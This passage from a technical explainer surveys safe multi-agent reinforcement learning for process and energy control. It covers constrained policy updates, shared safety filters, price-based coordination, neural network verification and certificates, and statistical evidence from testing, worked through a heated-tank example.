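Gu and colleagues extended constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to several agents in an algorithm called MACPO. Two policy updates may each be safe alone but unsafe together, so MACPO updates the agents one after another:

1. The agents run their current policies, and the algorithm estimates the reward and cost advantages from the results.
2. It puts the agents in a random order.
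3. The first agent looks for the policy with the highest reward advantage that keeps its predicted cost within budget and stays close to its old policy.
4. Each later agent does the same, but calculates its reward advantage as if the earlier agents had already switched to their new policies.

For two agents, the reward calculation uses the identity

A(s, a₁, a₂) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂)

where A₂ is the extra advantage of a₂ once a₁ is known. If each agent in turn makes its own term positive on average, the total is positive too. Taking turns also stops both heaters from learning to cover the same demand.

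For the costs, Gu and colleagues proved that each agent's new expected cost is at most

old cost + predicted change + ν(D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N)

Here D_h is the largest KL divergence in any state between agent h's old and new policies. The factor ν is 4γA_max / (1 − γ)², where A_max is the agent's largest cost advantage. The last term accounts for the effect of the other agents' updates. In the exact version of the algorithm, each agent must leave room under its cost limit for the changes that earlier agents have made. The reward then never falls, and every agent's expected cost stays within its limit after every update.

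That room can be very small. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 0.1, ν is 3,960. If an agent's cost is 1 below its budget and the predicted change is zero, the divergences of all the agents can total at most 0.00025. If each heater's policy draws its command from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and two heaters split the room equally, each can shift its average command by about 0.0016 of full power per update. With twelve heaters, each can shift it by about 0.0006.

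The guarantee also assumes exact advantages in every state and a safe starting policy. In practice, MACPO uses the same approximations as CPO, so an update may exceed the limit. Like CPO's bound, the guarantee covers only the expected cost, so individual breaches can still occur.

MAPPO-Lagrangian is a simpler algorithm than MACPO and replaces the hard constraints with multipliers. Each agent maximises its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage, where λ is the multiplier. The algorithm is based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps updates small by *clipping*. With a clipping threshold of 0.2, for example, raising an action's probability from 50% in one update stops improving the objective once the probability passes 60%. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), MAPPO-Lagrangian takes less computing than MACPO on most of the challenging tasks,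 but it does not guarantee hard constraints.

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose body parts were controlled by different agents. Both algorithms brought the cost close to zero, even when they started from unsafe policies. MACPO reduced it more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. Neither earned more than the best unconstrained algorithm, which broke the limits.

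### Dividing the cost of a breach

A team multiplier still penalises agents that had little to do with a breach. Zheng and colleagues keep one multiplier but divide each cost according to how strongly each agent's action influenced the breach. They use a simulation that can calculate zᵢ, the effect of a small change in agent i's action on the worst violation of the run. Agent i's weight is

wᵢ = zᵢ / (z₁ + … + z_N)

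and its cost is N × wᵢ × Δc, where Δc is the amount by which the team's worst violation has just grown. Suppose heater 2 were twice as strong as heater 1 and the tank passed its limit by 0.6 °C. The weights would be 1/3 and 2/3, so the heaters would pay 0.4 and 0.8. Their average is 0.6, so the division leaves the team's cost unchanged.

In a simulated task where several agents carry one load, Zheng and colleagues' method safely completed 1.6 to 5.1 times as many runs as other constrained methods. In a simulated traffic network, it let 50–68% more traffic through.

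The method would help less with two equal heaters. The weights measure how much a small change in a command matters, regardless of the command's size, so heater 1 at 30% power and heater 2 at full power would receive the same penalty. The penalty also grows only when the violation reaches a new peak, so a tank that reached 85.6 °C could stay there for the rest of the run with no further penalty. Finally, the method needs a differentiable model of the plant, and few plants have one.

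### One filter or two

A *central filter* receives every policy's command while the plant runs and corrects them together. For the two heaters, the rule that the margin may shrink by at most 60% per step becomes

2u₁ + 2u₂ ≤ 0.6 (85 − T)

At 83 °C, the two commands can total at most 0.6. The filter chooses the permitted pair closest to the policies' outputs by minimising the sum of the squared corrections. If both policies output full power, each heater gets 0.3. If they output 0.2 and 0.6, the filter lowers each command by 0.1. If the policies output zero for heater 1 and full power for heater 2, heater 2 gets the whole 0.6.

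Alternatively, the designer can divide the margin in advance and give each heater its own filter:

2uᵢ ≤ 0.3 (85 − T)

At 83 °C, each heater may then run at 0.3, whatever the other does. This requires only a thermometer reading and no messages, but it wastes capacity when one heater is idle. The table gives the temperature after one step from 83 °C with no demand.

| Requested commands | Two separate 60% filters | Central filter | Half the margin each |
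|---|---|---|---|
| Both heaters at full power | 85.4 °C | 84.2 °C | 84.2 °C |
| One at full power, one off | 84.2 °C | 84.2 °C | 83.6 °C |

The lower limit needs different treatment because the filters have to make the heaters supply enough heat to stay above it. Suppose each filter requires half of what the tank needs. If one heater fails while demand is 1.5 °C per step and the other supplies only its required half, the temperature settles at 42.5 °C, below the limit of 45 °C. If each filter instead requires enough heat for the whole demand, the tank sometimes gets more than it needs, but one heater alone can hold the limit. The designer can therefore divide the allowed heating between the heaters while requiring each to supply the whole minimum.

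Controllers can also share a margin by exchanging messages, without a central computer. In a simple *distributed filter*, heater 1 takes what it needs at 83 °C, up to 0.6, and sends heater 2 the amount left. No capacity is wasted, but heater 1 has priority unless the order changes. The heaters must act in turn. If both act at once, based only on the other being off in the previous step, each takes 0.6 and the tank reaches 85.4 °C again.

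*STEMS* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies barrier functions to eight simulated buildings that share a limit on their total load. The algorithm goes through the buildings one at a time, and each building's filter changes only that building's commands. If no permitted command exists, the building stops charging its battery and reduces heating or cooling. The filters check only the next step, so they may let a battery run down until no safe command is left. Breaches remained in 5.6% of the hourly steps, although the paper describes its barrier functions as mathematical guarantees.

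### Coordination through a price

Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, let agents coordinate through the multiplier λ, which works like a price for using a shared resource. They train each policy with λ as an extra input, so that it learns how to act at any price. In service, each agent keeps its own copy of the price and repeats two steps:

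1. It sets λᵢ to λᵢ + α(own use − c/N), or to zero if that is negative. Here c is the shared limit, and c/N is an equal share of it.
2. It moves λᵢ towards the average of its neighbours' prices.

Suppose two tanks share a power supply that allows an average total heater command of 0.8. One tank needs 0.6 and the other 0.2. If their controllers don't exchange messages, the penalty weight on the first tank's heating keeps rising, because 0.6 is more than its share of 0.4. Eventually its policy heats too little, even though the other tank uses only half its share. When the controllers exchange messages, the upward adjustment to one weight offsets the downward adjustment to the other, and both tanks get the heat they need.

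The same thing happened in a simulation of seven buildings with batteries and solar panels, two of which used twice as much energy as the others. The limit on average grid use was 27% of peak demand. Without messages, the buildings kept to the limit only by postponing some of their demand indefinitely, but with messages they also met their demand over time. The buildings with messages spent 0.09% more than when a central computer that knew the total set a single price. Under both arrangements, the buildings used about 5% less electricity than the limit allowed, so the test doesn't show how closely either arrangement could follow a tight limit.

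The penalty has to adapt while the system runs. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also trained 414 policies with different fixed penalties for grid use and unmet demand, and only seven stayed within the limit without postponing more and more demand.

The method assumes that one agent's actions do not affect another's state, which rules out two heaters in one tank or several boilers on one steam main. The limit applies to a long-run average, so the total can exceed it at any moment. That may be acceptable for a limit on average energy use, but a circuit breaker can trip during a brief overload.

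### Chemical plants

In chemical plants, the assumption of separate states often fails because material and heat flow from one section to the next. *Local Control is All You Need* (2022) divides control of a simulated vinyl acetate plant among local policies. Each policy controls one region and receives measurements only from that region, whereas in FKDPP every valve's rule uses the same measurements. The local policies coordinate by sharing their actions and passing messages. This could alert the column's policy that the reactor is about to send more material, before the column's own sensors detect it. The design achieved higher average scores than the baselines and learned from less data, but neither result measures how often the plant crossed a limit.

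Stability is the aim of Yao, Han and Yin (2024), in *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee*. They give each section of a plant a *Lyapunov function* Lᵢ, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and grows with the error. The total L = L₁ + … + L_N has to fall on average:

E[L(next state) − L(current state)] ≤ −α E[squared error]

One section's function may rise if the other sections' functions fall by more. A reactor can therefore move away from its target for a while to absorb a disturbance from its neighbour. The controllers exchange only single numbers during training, and they exchange nothing once they are in operation. Yao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated process with two reactors and a separator.

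Yao and colleagues assume in their proof that the controlled plant settles into one long-run pattern of behaviour, whatever its starting state, and acknowledge that this is hard to verify. Their conclusion that the expected squared error falls to zero cannot hold in a plant with persistent random disturbances, such as the tank's demand. Even a stable controller can breach a limit, for example by overshooting before the temperature settles.

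Distributed MPC, in which several MPC controllers exchange their plans, is the conventional alternative to RL. Han, Yao and Yin (2024), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control of Large-Scale Processes with Guaranteed Stability*, cite work in which cooperating MPC controllers matched a central one in stability and in keeping constraints, provided that the plant's sections had few connections. They argue for RL because distributed MPC needs an accurate model and, on nonlinear plants, often many rounds of calculation. To support that argument, a study would have to run both methods on the same plant and count how often each breaches the constraints.

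### Energy systems

Energy studies report more about limits. The table summarises three simulated examples.

| Study | System and agents | Baseline | Breaches (method / baseline) | Cost relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 33-point grid, 4 charging stations | MAPPO | Average voltage violation 0.0042 / 0.0061 | 5% lower |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 buildings | Fixed rules | 5.6% / 35.1% of steps | 21% lower |
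| Amaya-Corredor and colleagues | 7 buildings | One central price | Average limit kept in all 10 runs by both | 0.09% higher |

In *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained charging stations to buy electricity cheaply while keeping the grid's voltage within 5% of its nominal value. Each station has ten chargers and receives voltage and load readings only from its own connection point and the adjacent ones. Training used a Lagrangian multiplier to penalise the stations for voltage violations and undercharged cars.

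The paper reports about 45% fewer voltage violations, but that figure compares the method with a weaker algorithm. The reduction was 31% compared with MAPPO, the strongest baseline. Unmet demand also fell, from 0.76 to 0.58 kWh per car, so the stations did not reduce violations by withholding electricity. The method also added a network that reads recent measurements, so the multiplier may not explain the whole improvement. The study did not test droop control or any other conventional method, so it doesn't show whether the stations needed RL.

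Zhang and colleagues compared STEMS with conventional controllers, including an MPC baseline that breached limits in 33.0% of steps and cost 10% more than STEMS. But the MPC controller was probably poorly designed for the task, because it also left rooms more than 2 °C from their setpoints for 65% of the occupied time, compared with 13% for both STEMS and the fixed rules. The best learned baseline, which breached limits in 15.5% of steps, is a more useful comparison. STEMS still breached them in 5.6% of steps, or about 490 hours a year, which is far too often for a limit that protects equipment.

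The team also simulated power cuts, when buildings have to rely on their own batteries and solar panels, like a microgrid disconnected from the main grid. STEMS breached limits in 8.2% of steps, compared with 25.3% for a method that used penalties instead of filters. Both left almost the same share of demand unmet, so the filters reduced breaches without cutting off more demand. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining breaches to long cuts in cold weather, when the batteries ran too low.

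Multipliers may work better where breaches are common. In the *PowerZooJax* benchmark, a shared multiplier made twelve agents perform worse on a network that rarely left its permitted voltage band. In another of its tasks, one controller scheduled 54 generators on a network whose lines were often overloaded. Pan and colleagues found that multipliers cut the overload rate in this task from 36% to 6% and eliminated shortages of reserve power, but the daily cost rose from £1.58 million to £3.50 million. A simple rule that started the cheapest generators first and ignored the line limits cost £2.89 million.

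A plant that supplies both heat and electricity may need more than one of these designs. In the heating network at Darmstadt, two power units, a boiler and a storage tank all affect the same buffer temperature. The trial there used a single policy, and a plant that small may not need several agents. If each device had its own controller, the controllers would need a central filter or fixed shares of the temperature margin. A price would suit a limit on the average electricity that several such factories draw from the grid.

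### Lost messages, failed controllers and new equipment

The designs fail in different ways, so the choice depends partly on which failures a plant can tolerate.

| Design | Messages lost | One controller stops | Plant grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training without a filter | No effect if policies use only local data | Others face conditions they may not have trained for | Retrain if the critic covers the whole plant |
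| Central filter | Corrected commands don't arrive | Filter can give its share to others | Add the new unit to the filter |
| Fixed shares | No effect | Its share goes unused | Recalculate the shares |
| Price | Prices drift apart | Its share goes unused until N is updated | Known types of agent need no retraining |

With a central filter, as with a single heater, one lost message can take the tank past its limit if the heaters keep following their last commands. Switching the heaters off whenever a message is missing would protect the upper limit, but the tank would go cold during a long failure.

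It is safer for each heater to fall back on its fixed share, which depends only on the thermometer reading. At 84.2 °C, that allows 0.12 each, and the tank reaches 84.68 °C. This works even if just one heater loses contact and the central filter doesn't notice. At 83 °C, the filter might give heater 2 the whole 0.6 while heater 1 takes its fixed share of 0.3. Together they heat the tank to 84.8 °C, which is still within the limit.

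Fixed shares can become unsafe when someone adds equipment. Suppose each heater's filter lets it use up to 30% of the remaining margin per step. Adding a third heater to the original two brings the total to 90%, and the limit still holds. Adding a fourth brings it to 120%, so the tank can go from 83 to 85.4 °C in one step, above the 85 °C limit. Testing each new heater on its own would not reveal this problem, so engineers need to recalculate all the shares whenever they add one.

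A price scales more easily to many buildings. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained two policies, one for ordinary buildings and one for those with double demand, in 27 minutes. They used the same two policies for groups of 7 to 1,000 buildings, and the prices converged in every group. By their count, constrained methods that allow agents to affect each other's states had handled at most 20 agents. They did not test intermittent links between buildings. If one of seven buildings drops out and the rest still use c/7 as their share, a seventh of the limit goes unused. If a building keeps drawing electricity but stops sending its price, the others cannot compensate for it.

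None of the studies in this section used physical equipment. According to Su and colleagues, RL research on power grids relies mainly on simulation because trials on real grids are too risky, and the few tests on real equipment are mostly in low-risk settings such as buildings. Several learned controllers do run real equipment at the Fadhili gas plant, but without details of how they coordinate, we can't tell from this example which of these designs works.

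## What can be proved about a learned controller, and what can testing show?

Engineers can prove that a learned controller keeps a mathematical model of a plant within its limits. For most learned controllers, the proofs so far cover models with up to about six state variables, although proofs for plants with a special structure can cover thousands. These proofs do not cover differences between the model and the real plant. Operating the plant can reveal them, but the evidence builds up slowly. A plant that runs for 840 hours without a dangerous failure could still have a failure rate as high as one in 280 hours.

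### Three kinds of claim

Suppose the tank's policy is u = 0.1 × (85 − T), clipped to the heater's range. It stands in for a neural network here because it is easy to check by hand. An engineer might make three claims about it:

- At any reading between 84 and 85 °C, the heater command is at most 0.1. This is a property of the policy alone and needs no model of the tank.
- A tank that starts between 80 and 84.5 °C never goes above 85 °C. This depends on the policy and the tank equation together.
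- With 95% confidence, the real tank goes above 85 °C less than once in 280 hours on average. This is a statistical claim based on hours of operation.

Suppose the thermometer reads 1 °C low. The policy still gives the same command for each reading, and the modelled tank still stays below 85 °C. But if the real tank starts at 84.5 °C with no demand, the policy heats it to 84.8 °C and then to 85.04 °C. A proof would reveal this only if the model included the thermometer's error, and a test would reveal it only if the thermometer was already faulty when the test was run.

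### Bounding a network's output

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a range. Bezold and colleagues ran their compressed-air policy at a few fixed pressures. A verifier would also cover all the pressures in between, which requires bounding the policy's output over the whole range.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes the lowest and highest values through each operation. If T is between 80 and 84.5 °C, u is between 0.05 and 0.5. With no demand, the next temperature is T + 2u, so the method gives a maximum of 84.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 85.5 °C, which is above the limit.

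This is a false alarm because the calculation combines the highest temperature with the highest command, but the policy gives its highest command at the lowest temperature. Substituting the policy into the tank equation gives T' = 0.8T + 17, and the true maximum is 84.6 °C.

Splitting the range reduces the error, which here is a fifth of the range's width. The lower half, which ends at 82.25 °C, has a bound of 83.25 °C, but the upper half still has a bound of 85.05 °C. Splitting the upper half in two gives bounds of 83.93 and 84.83 °C, so three pieces are enough to prove that the limit holds. *Branch and bound* automates this and splits only the pieces where the limit is still unproven. The number of pieces can rise steeply with the number of variables.

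*Linear bound propagation* avoids much of the splitting by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the input. For this policy it finds T' = 0.8T + 17 and gives the exact maximum in one pass. Neural networks are harder because they contain units that bend the line. A common one, ReLU, outputs its input z if that is positive and zero otherwise. If z can be anywhere from a negative value l to a positive value h, the verifier encloses the output between two straight lines:

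αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l) / (h − l), for any α between 0 and 1

A ReLU stops the heater command from going below zero. For temperatures from 80 to 86 °C, z = 0.1 × (85 − T) runs from −0.1 to 0.5. The upper line allows a command as high as 0.083 at 85 °C, where the real command is zero. A network may have thousands of such units, and their errors can add up.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient calculation in training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The verifier can also tighten the bounds by adjusting α, which takes extra passes. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that bounding the function's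 curvature as well as its slope greatly reduces the number of pieces, though each piece takes slightly more computation to check.

Verifiers can now handle very large neural networks on some tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image-recognition network with 138 million parameters. Each proof covered small changes to a single image. A plant controller's network is usually much smaller, but a safety proof has to cover the controller's whole operating range.

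The contest also tested properties closer to plant control. One set of networks predicts the settings of a power grid, and the verifiers had to check whether the predictions could violate power balance or the limits on lines, generators and voltages by more than a set tolerance. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 problems, proving the property in 62 and finding counterexamples in 6. These proofs covered variations around a known pattern of demand, so they don't show how the networks behave when demand is very different.

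### Following the plant over many steps

*Reachability analysis* calculates a set that contains every state the plant could be in after one step, then starts the next step from that set. Errors accumulate from step to step. After ten steps on the tank, interval arithmetic gives a maximum of 94.3 °C, but the true maximum is 84.95 °C. Expressing each later temperature in terms of the starting temperature avoids this buildup of error.

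*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this idea to neural controllers with nonlinear plant models. Its program, CLIPPER, puts the network and the plant equations for all the steps into one calculation. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the range of a plant variable at any step, or the range of a unit inside the network.

One study tested CLIPPER and five other programs on 12 standard problems. The safety requirement appeared to hold in eight of the problems, and CLIPPER proved it in six. The largest systems with a proof had six state variables. Checking a cruise controller over 50 steps took 0.5 seconds, and checking an attitude controller over 30 steps took 3.5 seconds. None of the programs produced a proof for a 12-variable quadrotor.

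The difficulty of verification depends on more than the number of variables. CLIPPER took 865 seconds on a navigation problem with four variables, partly because it describes each set of states as a box, which fits poorly when the set rotates. In one test, two tighter ways of bounding the plant equations made the set of states 3.3 times smaller but took seven times as long.

A proof can fail even when the controller is safe, because the calculated set can include states the plant never reaches. A successful proof covers only the stated number of steps. Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with fixed time steps, so their proofs do not cover what happens between steps.

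### Proofs for unlimited time

A *certificate* is a function whose properties prove that a claim about the plant holds for all future steps. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) contrasts such proofs with reachability tools, which mostly cover a limited period.

A *barrier certificate* B proves that the plant never reaches an unsafe state. Unlike the barrier functions in safety filters, it does not change any commands. It needs a threshold δ such that

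1. B(x) ≤ δ in every starting state;
2. B(x) > δ in every unsafe state;
3. if B(x) ≤ δ now, then B(x') ≤ δ at the next step, for every allowed disturbance.

For the tank's upper limit, B can be the temperature itself and δ can be 85. If T is between 75 and 85 °C, the next temperature is 0.8T + 17 − w, which is at most 85 °C. Below 75 °C, the heater runs at full power and the next temperature is at most 77 °C. The proof therefore holds at every future step and for any demand. Like the 20% barrier filter, it would also hold for a heater up to five times as strong.

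A Lyapunov function V, the energy-like quantity that Yao and colleagues used, proves that the plant settles at a target. Here it has to shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step:

V(x') ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)

At a constant demand of 0.75, the tank settles at 81.25 °C. The function V = (T − 81.25)² shrinks by 36% per step, so the tank converges to 81.25 °C from any starting temperature between 77.5 and 85 °C.

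If demand varies, the tank never settles, and V can rise. Li and colleagues describe a version that allows for this by adding a term for the disturbance. For the tank, one can show that

V(x') ≤ 0.8 V(x) + 5(w − 0.75)²

With demand between 0 and 1.5, the last term is at most 2.81. If V starts at or below 2.81 / 0.2 = 14.06, it stays there, because the 20% decrease offsets the largest possible increase. V is in this range when the temperature is within 3.75 °C of 81.25 °C, so a tank that starts between 77.5 and 85 °C stays between those temperatures.

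### Training and checking a certificate

For most nonlinear plants, nobody knows a suitable certificate in advance, so researchers train a neural network to serve as one. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual two phases. Training makes the network satisfy the certificate's conditions at sampled states, and a verifier then checks them over the whole state space. Before verification, some researchers replace the trained network with a smaller one that is easier to check.

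The verifier turns each condition into an inequality. For a Lyapunov function V, it must show that at every state in a chosen box, either V is at or above a level ρ, or V shrinks enough and the next state stays in the box. α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by following gradients. If it finds none, it calculates bounds over the whole box, then splits the box where the bounds are too loose. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer. At the target, V is zero before and after the step, so a tiny error in the bounds would make the check fail. Engineers therefore allow a small tolerance or leave out a small region around the target.

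If the controller is also a neural network, the two networks can learn together. One method adds each counterexample to the training data and trains again. According to Li and colleagues, this often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. *Certified training* uses the verifier's bounds directly. It divides the states into regions and minimises the average of

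max(0, −g)

where g is the verifier's lower bound on the safety margin in a region. On a model of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, this produced networks that were five times faster to verify than those trained on counterexamples.

Loose bounds can make the controller overcautious. Interval arithmetic gives the tank's margin over 80–84.5 °C a lower bound of −0.5 °C, so training would reduce the heating even though the policy is already safe. Splitting the range into the three pieces used earlier reduces the penalty to zero. Certified training therefore also splits regions during training.

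Training the controller and certificate together can also extend the region that the proof covers. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Its checks could run 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, an established solver for nonlinear inequalities.

How long a check takes depends heavily on how close the certificate comes to violating its conditions. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, checked several networks with two hidden layers of 64 units by splitting the state space into regions. The easiest network took 1.7 seconds and needed 1,432 regions, while the solver dReal took more than ten minutes on the same network. The hardest took 36 minutes and needed about 3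 million regions. Most of the splitting happened where a condition was only just met.

### The largest systems with proofs

The VNN-COMP contest included 12 problems on safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three verifiers settled all 12, finding 6 valid certificates and 6 invalid ones. Of 80 Lyapunov problems based on the planar quadrotor, two verifiers each settled all 80, and the next best settled nine.

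*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) handles far larger systems by requiring them to be *monotone*, meaning that raising any state or input never lowers any later state. The highest state in each region then gives the worst case, so the method checks only the corners instead of sampling the whole region. It needs a simulator but not the plant's equations.

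| Study | System | State variables | Time | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akinwande and colleagues | Cruise control | 6 | 0.5 s | 50 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 s | 30 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Quadrotor | 12 | No proof | 50 |
| Alavi and colleagues | Road traffic | 1,000 | 542 s | Unlimited |
| Alavi and colleagues | Network of oscillators | 13,659 | 787 s | Unlimited |

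The tank with its present policy is monotone if we count lower demand as a higher input. But if the policy's gain were 0.6 instead of 0.1, a tank starting at 84 °C would heat up to 85.2 °C and one starting at 84.5 °C only to 85.1 °C, so checking only the hottest start would miss the worst case. A learned policy can therefore make a monotone plant non-monotone. Alavi and colleagues avoid this by training controllers from networks that are monotone by design. Their method does not verify arbitrary, already trained policies.

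The unsafe states also have to lie in one direction, such as "too hot" but not "too hot or too cold." The oscillator network has the layout of a real power grid, but each point is a simple oscillator with its own control input, which makes it much easier to control than a grid. The traffic example had disturbances but no learned controller. The method might fit some plants, such as networks of tanks that only pass heat to each other, but it often would not fit a chemical plant with cooling loops and competing reactions.

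Verifiers can be wrong. In VNN-COMP, 8 of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and an early version of a new program did so 955 times. These counts leave out any false proof that no other program refuted. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the controller's computer rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

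### Calculating a probability from a model

Sometimes no controller can rule out a breach, for example because demand has no firm upper bound. *Probabilistic model checking* then calculates how likely a breach is. It needs a model with a finite list of states and the probability of each transition between them.

A very coarse model of the tank could have three states: normal, near the limit and in breach. Suppose a normal tank has a 1% chance each hour of moving near the limit. From there, it has a 10% chance of a breach in the next hour and otherwise returns to normal. If N_k and L_k are the probabilities of a breach within k hours from the normal and near-limit states, then

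N_k = 0.99 N_{k−1} + 0.01 L_{k−1}

L_k = 0.1 + 0.9 N_{k−1}

Both start at zero. Repeating the calculation 24 times gives a 2.3% chance of a breach in a day. The program covers every possible path, so the result has no sampling error.

The result is accurate only if the model's probabilities are. If the chance of a breach from near the limit is really 20%, the daily figure is about 4.5%. Some programs accept a range for each probability and report the worst case. The model also has to satisfy the Markov assumption, so if the length of a cold spell affects what happens next, the state must include how long the cold has lasted. Each added controller with its own memory multiplies the number of states.

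### Bounding errors from data

*Conformal prediction* uses recorded errors to put a margin around a prediction, without assuming any particular distribution. Suppose an engineer records the largest error in an hour-ahead temperature forecast on each of 99 days. For 95% coverage, the method takes the 95th smallest of these errors, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. If that error is 1.2 °C, there is at least a 95% chance that the largest error on a new day will be at most 1.2 °C. Commands that keep the forecast at or below 83.8 °C will therefore keep the tank within its 85 °C limit on at least 95% of days.

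This works only if the new day is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that reordering the days would not change their joint probability. Summer records are not exchangeable with a winter day. A new policy can also break the assumption, because it takes the tank into conditions where the forecast may be less accurate. An engineer would therefore need to collect the records under the policy that will run the plant.

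The 95% is also an average over all kinds of days. If 4% of days are very cold, the margin could be too small on all of them without violating the guarantee. Stricter guarantees need more data. A margin that holds on 99.9% of days needs at least 999 days of records, or 2.7 years.

### Checking the assumptions while the plant runs

A *run-time monitor* checks measurements against a rule during operation and raises an alarm or starts a fallback controller if they break it. One useful rule is that measurements must fit the model used in a proof. If demand is between 0 and 1.5, each new temperature must lie between T + 2u − 1.5 and T + 2u. A reading outside that range means the heater, the demand or the thermometer differs from the model, so the proof no longer applies.

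The monitor misses faults that keep the readings within the allowed range. If the heater runs at 0.9, the temperature should rise by 0.3 to 1.8 °C, so a stuck thermometer triggers the monitor at the next step. At half power, the allowed change is from −0.5 to 1 °C, so a stuck thermometer passes because zero change is within the range. A constant thermometer error would also pass, as it would in the earlier check on predictions.

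A monitor also has to trigger early enough for the fallback controller to act. If a fault turned the heater to full power, the monitor would have to trigger at 83 °C or below to prevent a breach, and the fallback controller would have to be able to switch the faulty heater off.

### Proofs for several controllers

Verifying several controllers together can be very slow. If two networks each need 1,000 regions checked, verifying them together could mean checking a million combinations. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* instead verifies each controller separately, using a stated assumption about how the others behave.

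This method suits controllers that each have a fixed share of a margin. For example, if each of two heaters is guaranteed to use at most 30% of the margin below 85 °C, the engineer can check each policy against its own guarantee. If a supplier retrains one policy, only that policy needs a new check, as long as its guarantee stays the same.

The argument can fail if the guarantees depend on each other. Suppose heater 1 is guaranteed to stay within its 30% share whenever heater 2 does so in the same step, and heater 2 has the same guarantee with respect to heater 1. If both run at full power at 83 °C, the tank reaches 87 °C. Neither guarantee is violated, because each applies only if the other heater stays within its share.

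Making each heater's guarantee depend only on the other's behaviour at earlier steps fixes this. Each heater is guaranteed to stay within its share at the first step, and at every later step if the other has stayed within its own share at all earlier steps. Both are therefore within their shares at the first step, so both must be at the second, and so on.

Guarantees about what will eventually happen need more care. If each heater is guaranteed to start once the other has started, both guarantees hold even if both heaters stay off forever and the tank goes cold. At least one heater must be guaranteed to start without waiting for the other.

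### What hours without a failure show

Testing on the real plant includes faults that the model leaves out. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

λ = 3.0 / t

If the 840-hour trial at Yokkaichi had no dangerous failure, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures is about 0.0036 per hour, or one in 280 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial was too short to establish that.

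Safety standards can require dangerous failure rates no higher than a limit such as 0.00001 per hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller meets that limit takes about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of operation without a dangerous failure. If one occurs, the total rises to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. Three failure-free years at Yokkaichi would show only that the rate is below about 0.00011 per hour, which is 11 times the limit. Short trials are also poor at distinguishing good controllers from bad ones. A controller with a failure rate ten times the limit would have a 92% chance of completing an 840-hour trial without a dangerous failure.

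A hundred tanks running at once would collect 300,000 hours in about four months. But if they all run the same policy in the same mild season, they share the same weaknesses, and none of those hours tests the policy in a severe winter. Changing the policy also restarts the count unless the engineer can show that the change does not affect safety. If the policy is retrained every three months, no version would collect more than about 2,200 hours on a single tank, which gives a bound of 0.0014 per hour.

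### Simulating rare failures

A simulator can cover 300,000 hours of tank operation quickly, since that is only 6 million steps. The result applies to the real tank only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that lead to failures, which are often the least well measured.

Very rare failures are slow to find even in simulation. If one run in a million ends in a breach, estimating that probability to within about 10% takes around 100 million runs. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and correcting the result for the change. Suppose a breach occurs when demand peaks in all six hours of a run, and each hour has an independent 10% chance of a peak. The probability of a breach is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the simulator raises the chance of a peak to 50%, one run in 64 ends in a breach. The engineer counts each breach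 as (0.1 / 0.5)⁶ of a breach to recover the original probability, and about 6,300 runs give the same precision as 100 million ordinary ones.

Another method, *splitting*, estimates the probability in stages. It records the states in which runs first fall to 55 °C, starts new runs from those states to see how many reach 50 °C, and then does the same from 50 °C to 45 °C. If each of the three stages has a 1% chance, the overall probability is again one in a million, but each stage only has to simulate an event with a one-in-a-hundred chance.

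Both methods can give precise but misleading results if they rely on the wrong model of the plant. Peak hours usually cluster in cold weather. If any given hour has a 10% chance of being a peak hour, and a peak hour has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the probability of six in a row is 0.1 × 0.8⁵, or about 3.3%. This is about 33,000 times the one-in-a-million probability from the model that treats hours as independent, and drawing more samples from that model would not reveal the error. The simulated failures are still useful because they show engineers which sequences of events to investigate on the plant.

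### Replacing the network with a simpler policy

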